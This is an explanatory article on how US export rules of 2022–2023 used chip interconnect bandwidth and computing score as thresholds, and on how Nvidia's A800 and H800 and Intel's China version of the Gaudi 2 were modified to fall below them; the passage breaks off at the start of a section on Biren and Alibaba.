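# Interconnect bandwidth as an export control parameter: the Nvidia A800 and H800 and the US chip rules of 2022 and 2023

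## What do the links between AI chips do, and how does a US export control work?

Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, excluding its own memory. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a government licence to sell artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China if both their interconnect bandwidth and their computing speed were high enough. Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate AI training, then produced the A800 and H800, versions of its leading A100 and H100 chips for Chinese buyers. For AI work, the new versions computed as fast as the originals, but they exchanged data with other chips more slowly, so Nvidia could sell them in China without a licence. The US Commerce Department dropped the interconnect bandwidth test when it revised the rules in October 2023.

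### Why one model takes many chips

Training a large language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, through many small corrections as it processes text. The job is too big for one chip. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the company's own account of the hardware, reports 671 billion parameters for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s. At one byte each, the parameters alone fill 671 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training also has to store the corrections and other working data, so it needs several times more memory than the parameters alone.

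Time is the harder limit. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion operations for each token (a word or piece of a word). Nvidia lists a peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second for the A100 in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. A single A100 running continuously at that rate would need about 25 years for every trillion tokens, and developers now train large models on many trillions.

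Engineers therefore build clusters, in which many chips work on one job. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes a different batch of text. Each chip computes its own corrections to the model, and the chips must average these before the next step, or the copies drift apart. When a model is too large for one chip, engineers place different parts of it on different chips, and each chip then needs intermediate results from the others to continue. Real training runs combine several ways of splitting the work. In all of them, the chips must exchange data at every step, and these expensive machines sit idle while they wait for it.

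### Three paths for data

The fastest path connects a chip to its own memory, which sits beside the processor in the same package. On the A100 this path carries 1,555 or 2,039 gigabytes per second (GB/s), depending on the version. On the version of the H100 that large AI servers use, it carries 3,350 GB/s, according to Nvidia's datasheet.

Chips in the same server exchange data over a scale-up link. Nvidia's version, NVLink, runs at 600 GB/s on the A100 and 900 GB/s on the H100, both of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). In Nvidia's A100 servers, which hold up to sixteen GPUs, switches connect the chips so that any one can exchange data with any other at full NVLink speed. Nvidia (2020) advertised the result as "a single gigantic GPU".

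Data travel between servers over the scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet. They normally leave the chip through PCI Express (PCIe), the general-purpose connection inside a computer, and pass through a network card and a series of switches. DeepSeek's servers each hold eight H800s, and each chip has its own network card, which sends 50 GB/s.

| Connection (peak rate in GB/s; for NVLink and PCIe, both directions added) | A100 | H100 |
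|---|---|---|
| Chip to its own memory | 1,555 or 2,039 | 3,350 |
| NVLink, to chips in the same server | 600 | 900 |
| PCIe, to the network card and main processor | 64 | 128 |

At these peak rates, an H100 can read all 80 gigabytes of its memory in about 24 milliseconds. Sending the same data to another chip in the same server over NVLink would take about 180 milliseconds, and to another server through one of DeepSeek's network cards, 1.6 seconds. Engineers arrange training so that the heaviest traffic uses the fastest path.

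### Bits, bytes and directions

Manufacturers quote these speeds in different ways. Makers of network equipment count bits per second in one direction. Nvidia quotes NVLink in bytes per second, with eight bits to a byte, and adds the two directions together. A "400G" network card moves 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second each way, while the H100's 900 GB/s of NVLink is 450 GB/s each way. NVLink is therefore nine times as fast as the card, although the quoted figures of 900 and 400 differ by a factor of only a little over two.

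Sources use the figure 900 GB/s for more than one thing. On its H100 product page, Nvidia gives it as the speed of a different link, the one between the GPU and Nvidia's Grace central processor. Zhao and colleagues use it for the GB200 NVL72, a later Nvidia system that joins 72 chips in one rack, but they count only one direction, and the H100's rate in one direction is half that.

US regulators measure a chip's interconnect bandwidth by adding the transfer rates in both directions across all its inputs and outputs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls, set out this definition in a January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The total includes PCIe but excludes connections to other chips in the same package. Memory has a separate measure, "total DRAM bandwidth",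 named after the standard type of working memory. Any connection between the chip and DRAM must count towards one total or the other, so a designer cannot keep it out of both by relabelling it.

All these figures are peaks, and software achieves less. Nvidia cut the H800's NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB/s, or 200 GB/s in each direction, of which Zhao and colleagues could use about 160. For the network cards, they assume 40 of the nominal 50 GB/s, because small messages and delays along the route waste some of the capacity.

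Zhao and colleagues also calculate how link speed affects a finished model as it answers users. DeepSeek-V3 consists partly of "experts", sub-networks that sit on different chips, and the system sends each token's data to nine of them. With 32 tokens on each chip, one layer of the model has to move about 6 megabytes in total, out and back. That takes 121 microseconds at 50 GB/s and 6.7 microseconds at 900 GB/s. Over the model's 61 layers, with communication as the only bottleneck, the slower link limits output to about 67 tokens per second for each user and the faster one to about 1,200. They present both figures as theoretical ceilings and note that nobody had tested the second. Slow links limit training less, since chips can often compute and communicate at the same time.

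### How a US control works

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, Commerce has sole responsibility for investigating violations and enforcing these rules. The rules center on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology. Every entry has a code, and many also have technical parameters. In October 2022, BIS added entry 3A090 for advanced chips and entry 4A090 for computers and components that contain them (BIS, 2022).

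The entries on the control list do not name products. Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary for export administration, told exporters in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule* (2022) that the controls depend on a chip's technical parameters, not on a definition of AI. This makes the rule predictable, because a company can compare a chip's datasheet with the list to learn whether the chip is controlled, and a designer can do the same with a planned chip's specifications before it is built.

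Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination and on the reason for control that BIS has attached to its entry. In 2022, BIS controlled 3A090 for "regional stability" when the destination was China, and for anti-terrorism when it was Iran, Syria or North Korea. BIS treated Hong Kong as part of China but set separate requirements for Macau. It also created an entry for less powerful processors, 3A991.p, and attached only the anti-terrorism reason to it, so an exporter could send such a chip to an ordinary Chinese customer without a licence.

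*More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023) reported that the revised rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023, kept the licence requirement for the whole of China. Since that date, exporters have also needed a licence to supply a foreign subsidiary if its parent company is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, according to BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 described in a trade-law note, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

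Exporters apply to BIS for licences, and BIS publishes the policy it uses to judge applications. For most applications to send advanced chips to China, the 2022 policy was a presumption of denial, meaning BIS would refuse unless the applicant showed strong reasons to approve. Kendler said BIS would instead review applications case by case for facilities owned by American or allied-country companies.

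BIS can change this policy without changing the list entry. For buyers in China and Macau, its January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100 with faster memory. Among other conditions, an independent American laboratory must check every shipment, and a supplier may export no more than half the volume it has shipped to US customers. Decisions about individual products have been less steady. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts how the government halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the US limits, in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. A licence does not guarantee trade either. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping its US-approved AI chips to China (AsiaOne,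 *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

An end-use control requires a licence because of what the buyer will do with an item, even if the item's specifications alone would not require one. The October 2022 rule included an end-use control for supercomputers in China. Whether it applies depends on what the seller knows, and Kendler told exporters that they had to look into their customers and could not ignore public information about a buyer's plans.

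In November 2026, BIS used the same method against remote access. Its stated purpose was to stop companies from getting round the limits on physical shipments by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). Since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or about 760 H100s. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

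When BIS wants to act faster than it can write a rule, it can send a company an "is informed" letter, a notice that the company needs a licence to export named products or products with certain specifications. Nvidia and AMD announced in 2022 that they had received such letters, which covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI250 and MI250X. A letter binds only its recipient, and a participant in Kendler's briefing pointed out that the manufacturers who build these chips into servers had not received one. Kendler would not comment on individual letters but confirmed that such manufacturers could ship the finished computers to China without a licence until the new list entries took effect on 21 October 2022, several weeks after Nvidia's own licence requirement began.

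Finally, the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to some goods made abroad. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so a control only on goods leaving the United States would miss a chip shipped from Taiwan to China. The rule brings a foreign-made item under US regulations if the item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. The rule's reach is wide because advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools.

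In October 2022 BIS wrote one such rule for advanced chips and another for supercomputers. It also tightened an existing rule for 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, which names buyers subject to special licence requirements. Kendler made clear that the chip rule covers Chinese designs that meet the parameters. A Chinese company that has its own chips made at a foreign factory therefore faces the same thresholds as Nvidia.

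### Main dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | BIS informs Nvidia and AMD by letter that they need licences to sell their most advanced AI chips to China |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues the first general rule on AI chips; entry 3A090 takes effect on 21 October |
| Late 2022 to late 2023 | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800 in China |
| 17 November 2023 | The revised rule, without the interconnect test, takes effect |
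| April to July 2025 | The US government halts exports of Nvidia's H20 to China, then reverses the decision |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves H200-class chips for China to case-by-case review |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says that it has stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China |
| 19 November 2026 | The end-use control on data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely takes effect |

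## What did the October 2022 rule measure, and why did it set two thresholds?

Entry 3A090.a, the first general description of restricted AI chips on the US control list, rests on two numbers: the chip's aggregate bidirectional transfer rate, which is BIS's measure of interconnect bandwidth, and a computing score. Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

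- an aggregate bidirectional transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more, and
- a computing score of 4,800 or more, calculated as peak speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) × bit length.

BIS slightly changed the formula for the computing score in October 2023 and renamed it total processing performance, according to Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023).

### How the rule counted link speed

The A100's NVLink alone supplies 600 GB/s, which is exactly the threshold. The rule counts every connection to other chips, so PCIe brings the total to 664 GB/s.

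BIS applied the threshold to chips that "have or are programmable to have" this rate. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid the control by disabling some links in software, since a buyer might re-enable them. It had to limit the chip in a way the buyer could not undo, as Nvidia later did with the A800.

The rule did not count connections to "volatile memories", such as DRAM, which lose their contents when the power goes off. If BIS had counted them, the RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia put on sale in October 2022, would have exceeded the 600 GB/s threshold without any fast link to another chip, because it exchanges data with its memory at about 1,000 GB/s. With memory excluded, the figure reflects how well a chip can work with other chips, so entry 3A090 put no limit on memory speed.

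In this entry, unlike in its 2026 definition, BIS did not explain how to treat several pieces of silicon joined inside one package.

### How the rule counted computing speed

AI chips usually run about twice as fast when the numbers they work with are half as long. The A100's peak rate is 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying each rate by the bit length puts both on one scale, and the A100 scores 4,992 either way. BIS gave the example of a chip that could reach 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

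If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. AI chips usually score highest at short bit lengths. At 64 bits, the precision that much scientific computing requires, the A100 peaks at 19.5 trillion operations per second and would score only 1,248.

Exporters had to use the highest speed that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. This is a theoretical maximum, calculated from the chip's design on the assumption that every part is working at once. *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced* lists the A100 with 432 tensor cores, which do most of its AI arithmetic, and a clock speed of 1.41 billion cycles per second. Each tensor core can perform 512 operations on 16-bit numbers per cycle (256 multiplications and 256 additions), which gives a total of 312 trillion operations per second. An exporter can look up the published figure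 in minutes, whereas a control based on the speed achieved in practice would need an agreed benchmark and someone to run it.

BIS made an exception for one commonly advertised figure, a chip's speed on sparse models. These models have enough zeros in the right places that Nvidia's recent chips can skip some multiplications, and Nvidia advertises twice the normal speed for them. BIS told exporters to use the speed for ordinary, or dense, models, so the A100 scores 4,992 rather than 9,984.

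The definition of bit length was less clear. BIS defined it as the highest bit length of any input or output of an operation. The A100's tensor cores can multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results as 32-bit numbers. Read literally, the definition would make this a 32-bit operation and double the score. BIS's worked example and Kendler's summary of the threshold, "300 TOPS at 16 bits", both suggest that it counts as a 16-bit operation. The A100 and H100 exceed 4,800 either way, but the status of a chip with a 16-bit speed between 150 and 300 trillion operations per second could depend on which reading applies.

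BIS also wrote the computing test to cover designs that differ greatly from Nvidia's. Besides conventional processors, it lists "primitive computational units", such as artificial neurons built in hardware, components that calculate with light, and memristors, which store a value as electrical resistance. Each time such a unit updates its output from N inputs, the update counts as 2N − 1 operations, so a unit with ten inputs performs 19 operations per update. Adjustable weights count as inputs. Analogue units have no bit length, so BIS multiplied their speed by 8. If a chip combines several kinds of unit, the exporter adds up their scores, so a designer cannot stay below 4,800 by dividing the work among them.

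A company also could not avoid the licence requirement by classifying its chip under another entry on the control list, such as one for chips that perform encryption. Kendler told exporters that any listed item that met the parameters of 3A090 would need a licence for China.

Entry 4A090 covers a complete computer if any chip inside it exceeds the limits in 3A090.a. An exporter therefore assesses each GPU in an eight-GPU server separately, without adding up the chips' computing scores. Only the separate supercomputer control took account of a machine's total computing power.

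### The test applied to four Nvidia chips

The table applies the two thresholds to Nvidia's published peak figures. The V100 is the data-centre chip that preceded the A100, and the H100 listed is the version for large AI servers.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed, dense (trillion operations per second) | Computing score | NVLink plus PCIe (GB/s) | Covered by 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 2,000 | 300 + 32 = 332 | No |
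| A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 600 + 64 = 664 | Yes |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | about 15,800 | 900 + 128 = 1,028 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 330 | about 5,300 | 0 + 64 = 64 | No |

The A100 exceeds the computing threshold by only 4 percent, while the H100's score is a little over three times the A100's. Gwennap's *Nvidia Hopper Leaps Ahead* also puts the H100's raw performance at three times the A100's.

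The RTX 4090 scores higher than the A100 on computing performance, yet Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence because it has no NVLink and its PCIe connection provides about a tenth of the rule's bandwidth threshold. The V100 is well below both the computing and bandwidth thresholds.

### The letters of August 2022

The government had already paired computing speed with link speed in its letter to Nvidia of 26 August 2022, six weeks before it issued the rule. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* quotes Nvidia's account of the letter in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The letter required a license to export to China or Russia the A100, the forthcoming H100, systems containing them, and any future Nvidia chip "achieving both peak performance and chip-to-chip I/O performance" at or above thresholds "roughly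 equivalent to the A100". Chip-to-chip I/O (input/output) performance is link speed.

Nvidia did not publish the thresholds in the letter, but those in the October rule fit its description closely. The 600 GB/s limit equals the A100's NVLink bandwidth, and 4,800 is just below the A100's computing score. Officials probably began with the product they wanted to stop and then set general limits that covered it.

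*U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022) reported that AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in these chips, could still sell its older MI100 despite receiving its own letter. This is consistent with a threshold near the A100's performance, since the MI100's peak of about 185 trillion 16-bit operations per second gives it a score of roughly 2,950.

The government told Nvidia that it wanted to address the risk of military use in China and Russia. Nvidia disclosed the letter on 31 August and warned investors that it could lose about $400 million in sales to China in a single quarter. The letter also put the H100's development at risk, since part of that work took place in China, but the government soon allowed the exports Nvidia needed to finish the chip, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* reported. Nvidia meanwhile told investors that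 it would try to supply Chinese customers with products the licence requirement didn't cover. It knew by then that a product could avoid the requirement by staying below the threshold for either computing speed or link speed.

### Why BIS required both

BIS explained the purpose of the controls at length, describing in the rule's introduction how China could use advanced computing to design nuclear weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. But where it presented the new chip entry, it gave no reason for choosing 600 GB/s or for combining link speed with computing speed.

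Kendler came closer to giving a reason, telling exporters that the restrictions applied only to chips with very high performance that were "also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips". BIS had designed the measures narrowly, to reach only the most advanced chips and supercomputers then in existence and to limit the effect on ordinary trade. Kendler also linked military AI to supercomputing, but the briefing did not mention gaming, consumer products or chips meant for a single computer.

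The explanation for the link threshold comes from outside analysts. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an October 2022 paper by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the most explicit account. It argues that the White House used the threshold to confine the controls to chips designed to work together in the data centres that train and run large AI models. China could still buy powerful chips intended for individual computers, such as, in Allen's example, those in video game consoles.

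This interpretation makes engineering sense because training a large model requires a cluster of chips, while a gaming card does nearly all its work without other GPUs. The rule's exclusion of memory bandwidth also supports it, since counting that bandwidth would have treated training chips and gaming cards alike.

Consoles are a poor example, however. The PlayStation 5 performs about 10 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which gives it a computing score of about 330, so the computing threshold alone would not have restricted it. Nor would it have restricted Nvidia's fastest earlier gaming card, the RTX 3090 Ti, which scores about 2,560. If BIS wanted to spare consumer products, the link threshold mostly helped ones that were not yet on sale. It kept the RTX 4090, which went on sale five days after BIS issued the rule, free of the restriction, and it would have mattered more as later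 gaming cards grew faster.

In CNAS's *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse*, Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, similarly describes looking for a "sweet spot between computing power and interconnect bandwidth". According to the article, controlling computing power alone would be simpler but would also restrict less powerful chips, possibly including graphics chips for video games, a market it values at $40 billion a year.

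The August letters suggest that officials may simply have taken the thresholds from the A100's specifications, to restrict any chip at least as good. That would explain the numbers but not why they chose those properties. The A100 also had more and faster memory than the V100, and BIS could have based a threshold on either memory size or speed. Its choice of link speed, together with Kendler's remark about sending information to other chips, suggests that officials had clusters in mind. That they also wanted to protect gaming products is still an inference.

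Using link speed alone would also have been impractical, because a licence requirement for every chip above 600 GB/s would have covered the chips inside network switches, which only move data and cannot be used to train a model. By 2022, leading switch chips for data-centre Ethernet networks could carry 25.6 terabits per second, or 3,200 GB/s, in each direction.

### Earlier controls on link speed

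Link speed was already a control parameter before 2022. When BIS amended the control list that October, it reprinted several older paragraphs that deal with connections between processors:

- Paragraph 3A991.a.3 covers microprocessors with more than one data bus, instruction bus or serial port for direct connection to other microprocessors working in parallel, at a transfer rate of 2.5 megabytes per second.
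- Paragraph 4A994.j covers equipment designed to connect separate computers at more than 80 megabytes per second. It does not apply to a computer's internal connections or to "network access controllers".
- Paragraph 4A994.c has no speed limit of its own. It covers electronic assemblies designed to increase performance by combining 16 or more processors.

These older controls rest on an idea similar to 3A090's, that a buyer can build a powerful computer out of many weaker parts if the parts can communicate quickly enough. But the older controls are much milder. BIS controls the items only for anti-terrorism reasons, so an exporter can normally send them to China without a licence.

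3A991.a and 3A090 also use link speed differently. A microprocessor falls under 3A991.a if it meets any one of three conditions. It has a fast connection to other processors, it has a clock frequency above 25 megahertz, or it handles numbers of 32 bits or more and performs at least 5 billion operations per second. Under 3A090, a fast connection counts only if the chip also has a high computing score.

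A fixed threshold covers more products each year as technology improves, unless the government raises it or manufacturers deliberately stay below it. Ordinary computer processors passed the old limit of 25 megahertz decades ago, and the 600 GB/s threshold of 2022 is 240,000 times the older rate limit in 3A991.a.3.

### How a chip could escape

3A090.a covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chip with links below 600 GB/s fell outside the entry however fast it computed. A chip with links of 599 GB/s and a computing score of 100,000 would have needed no licence under this entry, while one with 600 GB/s and a score of 4,800 would have needed one. The rule did not account for the possibility that much faster computing could make up for slightly slower links.

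A designer could therefore reduce whichever property customers would miss less. The A100 was close to both limits, so cutting its computing speed by about 4 percent or its total link bandwidth by about 10 percent would have taken it outside the rule. For the H100, Nvidia would have had to cut computing speed by 70 percent but link bandwidth by only about 42 percent. Since buyers of AI chips pay above all for computing speed, reducing link bandwidth was the natural choice.

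A licence requirement for chips that met either condition would have removed this choice, but at these thresholds it would also have covered the RTX 4090 and the network switch chips. BIS did use an either-or test elsewhere in the same rule, in entry 3A991.p, which covers chips with a speed of at least 8 TOPS, whatever the bit length, or a transfer rate of at least 150 GB/s. BIS could set such low limits because the entry does not require a licence for ordinary Chinese customers. An A100 with slower links would move from 3A090 to this entry.

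In *DeepSeek*, written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen (2025) reports what unnamed government sources said they had expected from the rule. They knew that it would block the A100 and H100, and they inferred that Chinese customers would have to make do with the V100, which has about 40 percent of the A100's computing speed and an eighth of the H100's. They had also considered that Nvidia might design a chip for China that exceeded only one of the thresholds, but they assumed that this would take several years, as a new AI chip normally does.

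These are recollections from anonymous sources, reported more than two years later, but they explain why the gap might have seemed tolerable. If a new design took years, BIS would have time to revise the thresholds before the chip reached the market. BIS had already invited comments, due by 12 December 2022, on whether these chips needed "a broader or different scope of control". But Nvidia was selling the A800 in China before the end of 2022.

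## What did Nvidia and other designers change to get under the threshold?

Nvidia had a chip below the threshold within about ten weeks of the government's letter of 26 August 2022. On 7 November it confirmed that it was offering the new chip, the A800, to customers in China. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reported that at least two Chinese server makers were already advertising the A800, one of which had previously promoted the same product with the A100. Nvidia said that the A800 had gone into production "in Q3". This could mean the calendar quarter, which ended in September, before BIS issued its general rule, or Nvidia's own third quarter, which ran until late October. The company would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department, and the department declined to comment.

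The A800 was a China variant, an existing chip altered to fall below a US export threshold. The officials who expected a chip below the threshold to take several years were thinking of a new design. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Reuters that the A800 looked like "a repackaged A100". The server maker Lenovo sold the A800 in China, Hong Kong and Macau, where it did not offer the A100. Lenovo Press' product guide *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists NVLink speed as the "only difference" between the two chips, with 400 GB/s on the A800 and 600 GB/s on the A100.

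Nvidia announced the H800, the equivalent version of the H100, on 21 March 2023. The table compares the four chips in the 80-gigabyte form that large AI servers use.

| Peak figures | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, dense (trillion operations per second) | 312 | 312 | 989 | 989 |
| 64-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 19.5 | 19.5 | 67 | about 1 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
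| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2,039 | 2,039 | 3,350 | 3,350 |
| NVLink (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| PCIe (GB/s) | 64 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| NVLink plus PCIe (GB/s) | 664 | 464 | 1,028 | 528 |
| Computing score under the 2022 rule | 4,992 | 4,992 | about 15,800 | about 15,800 |

Less than six months after the rule took effect, Chinese companies were using the H800, which has more than three times the A100's computing speed but two-thirds of its NVLink bandwidth. An H800 can perform about 2,470 16-bit operations in the time it takes to move one byte over NVLink, compared with 520 for an A100.

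Nvidia did not change PCIe, so each chip's connection to the network outside the server was as fast as before. NVLink was still faster, at four times the speed of a 400-gigabit network card, down from nine times.

### Conflicting reports about the H800

The early reports disagreed because Nvidia did not publish the H800's specifications when it announced the chip. *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* (Nellis and Lee, 2023) quoted a spokesperson who would say only that the company's "800 series products are fully compliant with export control regulations". The article's one technical detail came from an unnamed source in the Chinese chip industry, who said Nvidia had mainly cut the chip-to-chip transfer rate, to about half the H100's.

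Data Center Dynamics cited this Reuters story but put the new rate at "around 300GBps", which does not appear in the story. That rate is half of 600 GB/s, the NVLink bandwidth of the A100 and the H100's plug-in card. The H100 server module has 900 GB/s, half of which is 450 GB/s.

Zhao and colleagues report that the server module's bandwidth was cut from 900 to 400 GB/s, which is 44 percent of the original, so the Chinese source was roughly right. The lower figure of 300 GB/s is impossible, because they achieved 160 GB/s in each direction, or 320 GB/s in total.

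The same paper also mentions a cut in 64-bit performance "for regulatory compliance", which the early reports missed. Sellers' specification sheets list about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second for the H800 module, compared with 67 trillion for the H100. This makes the H800 a poor chip for weather models or nuclear simulations, which need high precision, but it hardly matters for language models, which developers train at 16 bits or fewer.

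Nvidia had no reason under entry 3A090 to cut the H800's 64-bit speed, because the chip's 16-bit speed alone puts it far above the computing threshold. The likelier reason is the separate control on supercomputers, which counts 64-bit operations. Nvidia did not explain the change, and it had left the A800's 64-bit speed unchanged.

### Plug-in cards and server modules

Nvidia sells these chips as plug-in cards and as server modules, and the slower NVLink matters much more for the modules. A card fits a standard PCIe slot in an ordinary server. A module, which Nvidia calls SXM, sits on a special board whose wiring or switches connect it to every other module on the board over NVLink.

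NVLink connects a plug-in card to only one other GPU. Nvidia's A100 datasheet lists an "NVLink Bridge for 2 GPUs", which connects two neighbouring cards at 600 GB/s. In a server with eight cards, each card therefore reaches one other card through NVLink and the remaining six through PCIe, at 64 GB/s. Replacing A100 cards with A800 cards slows only the connection within each pair, whereas the same change in a server built from modules slows every connection between GPUs.

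The size of the H800's cut also depends on which form of the H100 it is compared with. Nvidia reduced the bandwidth of both forms to 400 GB/s, a third less than the H100 card's 600 GB/s and 56 percent less than the module's 900 GB/s.

Lenovo sells the NVLink bridge as a separate part, so a buyer can run A100 cards without NVLink. Leaving out the bridge would not have made the cards exportable, because the rule described what the chip itself could do, and a buyer in China could have added the bridge later.

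### How to slow a link

NVLink is a bundle of identical links. The A100 has twelve of them and the H100 eighteen, and each carries 50 GB/s, counting both directions. Each link has several lanes, each of which is a pair of wires carrying one stream of bits. A manufacturer can reduce the total bandwidth by switching off some links or lanes, or by running them all more slowly.

Eight links at full speed carry exactly 400 GB/s. The A800 and H800 both have this rate despite starting from different totals, so Nvidia probably left eight links working on each, switching off four on the A800 and ten on the H800. But Nvidia has not published its method, and twelve links at two-thirds speed would also give the A800 400 GB/s.

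Either way, Nvidia went further than the rule required. Even with PCIe included, an A100 with ten working links would have had 564 GB/s, and an H100 with nine, 578 GB/s. Nvidia may have left a wider margin in case BIS counted the connections differently.

The manufacturer also has to decide where to impose the limit. The simplest place is the driver, the software through which a computer controls the chip, but the buyer could replace it. Firmware, which is stored on the card itself, is harder to change, especially if the chip accepts only versions with the manufacturer's digital signature. Fuses, which are microscopic connections that the factory can permanently alter with an electric current, are even more durable. The chip reads them when it starts up and keeps the marked parts switched off.

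Chipmakers routinely disable parts of finished chips in this way, often because those parts are faulty. The A100's silicon has 512 tensor cores, and Nvidia sells it with 432 of them active. Lenovo's A800 guide lists all 512, apparently by mistake, since 512 cores at the A100's clock speed would perform about 370 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the guide gives 312 trillion. Nvidia's datasheet for a 40-gigabyte workstation version of the A800 lists 432. Disabling links would also explain how Nvidia had the A800 ready so soon, because it requires no new silicon.

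How designers limited the bandwidth mattered legally, because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the threshold rate. In similar wording, Nvidia told Reuters in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control and cannot be programmed to exceed it". If that is accurate, buyers could not restore the missing bandwidth with software. Nvidia did not say in the statement whether it used fuses, locked firmware or some other method.

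Lenovo Press lists the same NVLink bridge for H100 and A800 cards, which is indirect evidence that the bandwidth limit is in the GPU or elsewhere on the card rather than in the bridge. DeepSeek's experience suggests that the limit was also hard to remove. Its engineers wrote their own software for moving data between chips and had good reason to want more bandwidth, but they still designed their model around 400 GB/s.

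An official would have found the claim difficult to check. In a 2022 article about a Chinese chip, *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*, the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis argued that the US government could not confirm that a designer had permanently disabled a link, and that the rule gave no guidance on inactive parts of a chip. The argument applies equally to the A800. A laboratory can measure how fast a link runs, but it cannot prove that nobody will find a way to run it faster.

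### Intel's Gaudi 2

Intel also made a version of an AI chip for China, the Gaudi 2, which has built-in Ethernet ports instead of a link like NVLink. According to Intel (2023), the regular version has 24 ports of 100 gigabits per second each. That is 2.4 terabits per second, or 300 GB/s, in each direction and 600 GB/s in total, exactly the threshold. PCIe adds 64 GB/s, which gives the Gaudi 2 the same total as the A100. Its peak speed of roughly 430 trillion 16-bit operations per second also puts it above the computing threshold.

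The Chinese version has 21 ports. Intel's *Habana Gaudi 2 AI Mezzanine Card Datasheet HL-225B* describes it as "customized to address US regulations for China solution". The number fits the rule precisely:

| Working ports | Ethernet (GB/s, both directions) | With PCIe (GB/s) | Below 600? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 600 | 664 | No |
| 23 | 575 | 639 | No |
| 22 | 550 | 614 | No |
| 21 | 525 | 589 | Yes |

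Intel evidently counted PCIe towards the total, because otherwise it could have kept 23 ports. It also kept as much bandwidth as the rule allowed, whereas Nvidia left a wide margin. The memory stayed at 96 gigabytes and the power rating at 600 watts.

The missing ports may not have slowed the connections inside a server. In Intel's standard design, a server holds eight Gaudi 2 chips. Each chip uses three ports to reach each of the other seven, which takes 21 ports, and the last three lead to the network outside. If Chinese servers kept this layout, they lost the built-in ports to the outside network, and buyers would have had to connect servers through separate network cards. Intel's datasheets are consistent with this. The one for the regular version mentions connections through standard Ethernet switches, while the one for the Chinese version mentions only direct connections between chips.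 However, Shilov, in *Intel Launches Cut-Down AI Accelerator Gaudi 2 for Chinese Market*, describes the change as a cut to the links between chips inside a server.

Intel launched the chip in Beijing on 11 July 2023. The server makers Inspur, New H3C and xFusion planned to sell machines containing it, according to Liang's *Intel offers customized AI processors to China*, and Inspur alone had 37 percent of the Chinese AI server market in 2022. But Liang noted that nobody had reported large-scale use of the Gaudi 2 in Europe or America after more than a year on sale there, and Shilov doubted that companies with software written for Nvidia's chips would move that software to Intel's.

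### Biren and Alibaba

The foreign direct product rule held Chinese designers to the same thresholds, so their immediate problem was convincing TSMC that it could legally make their chips.

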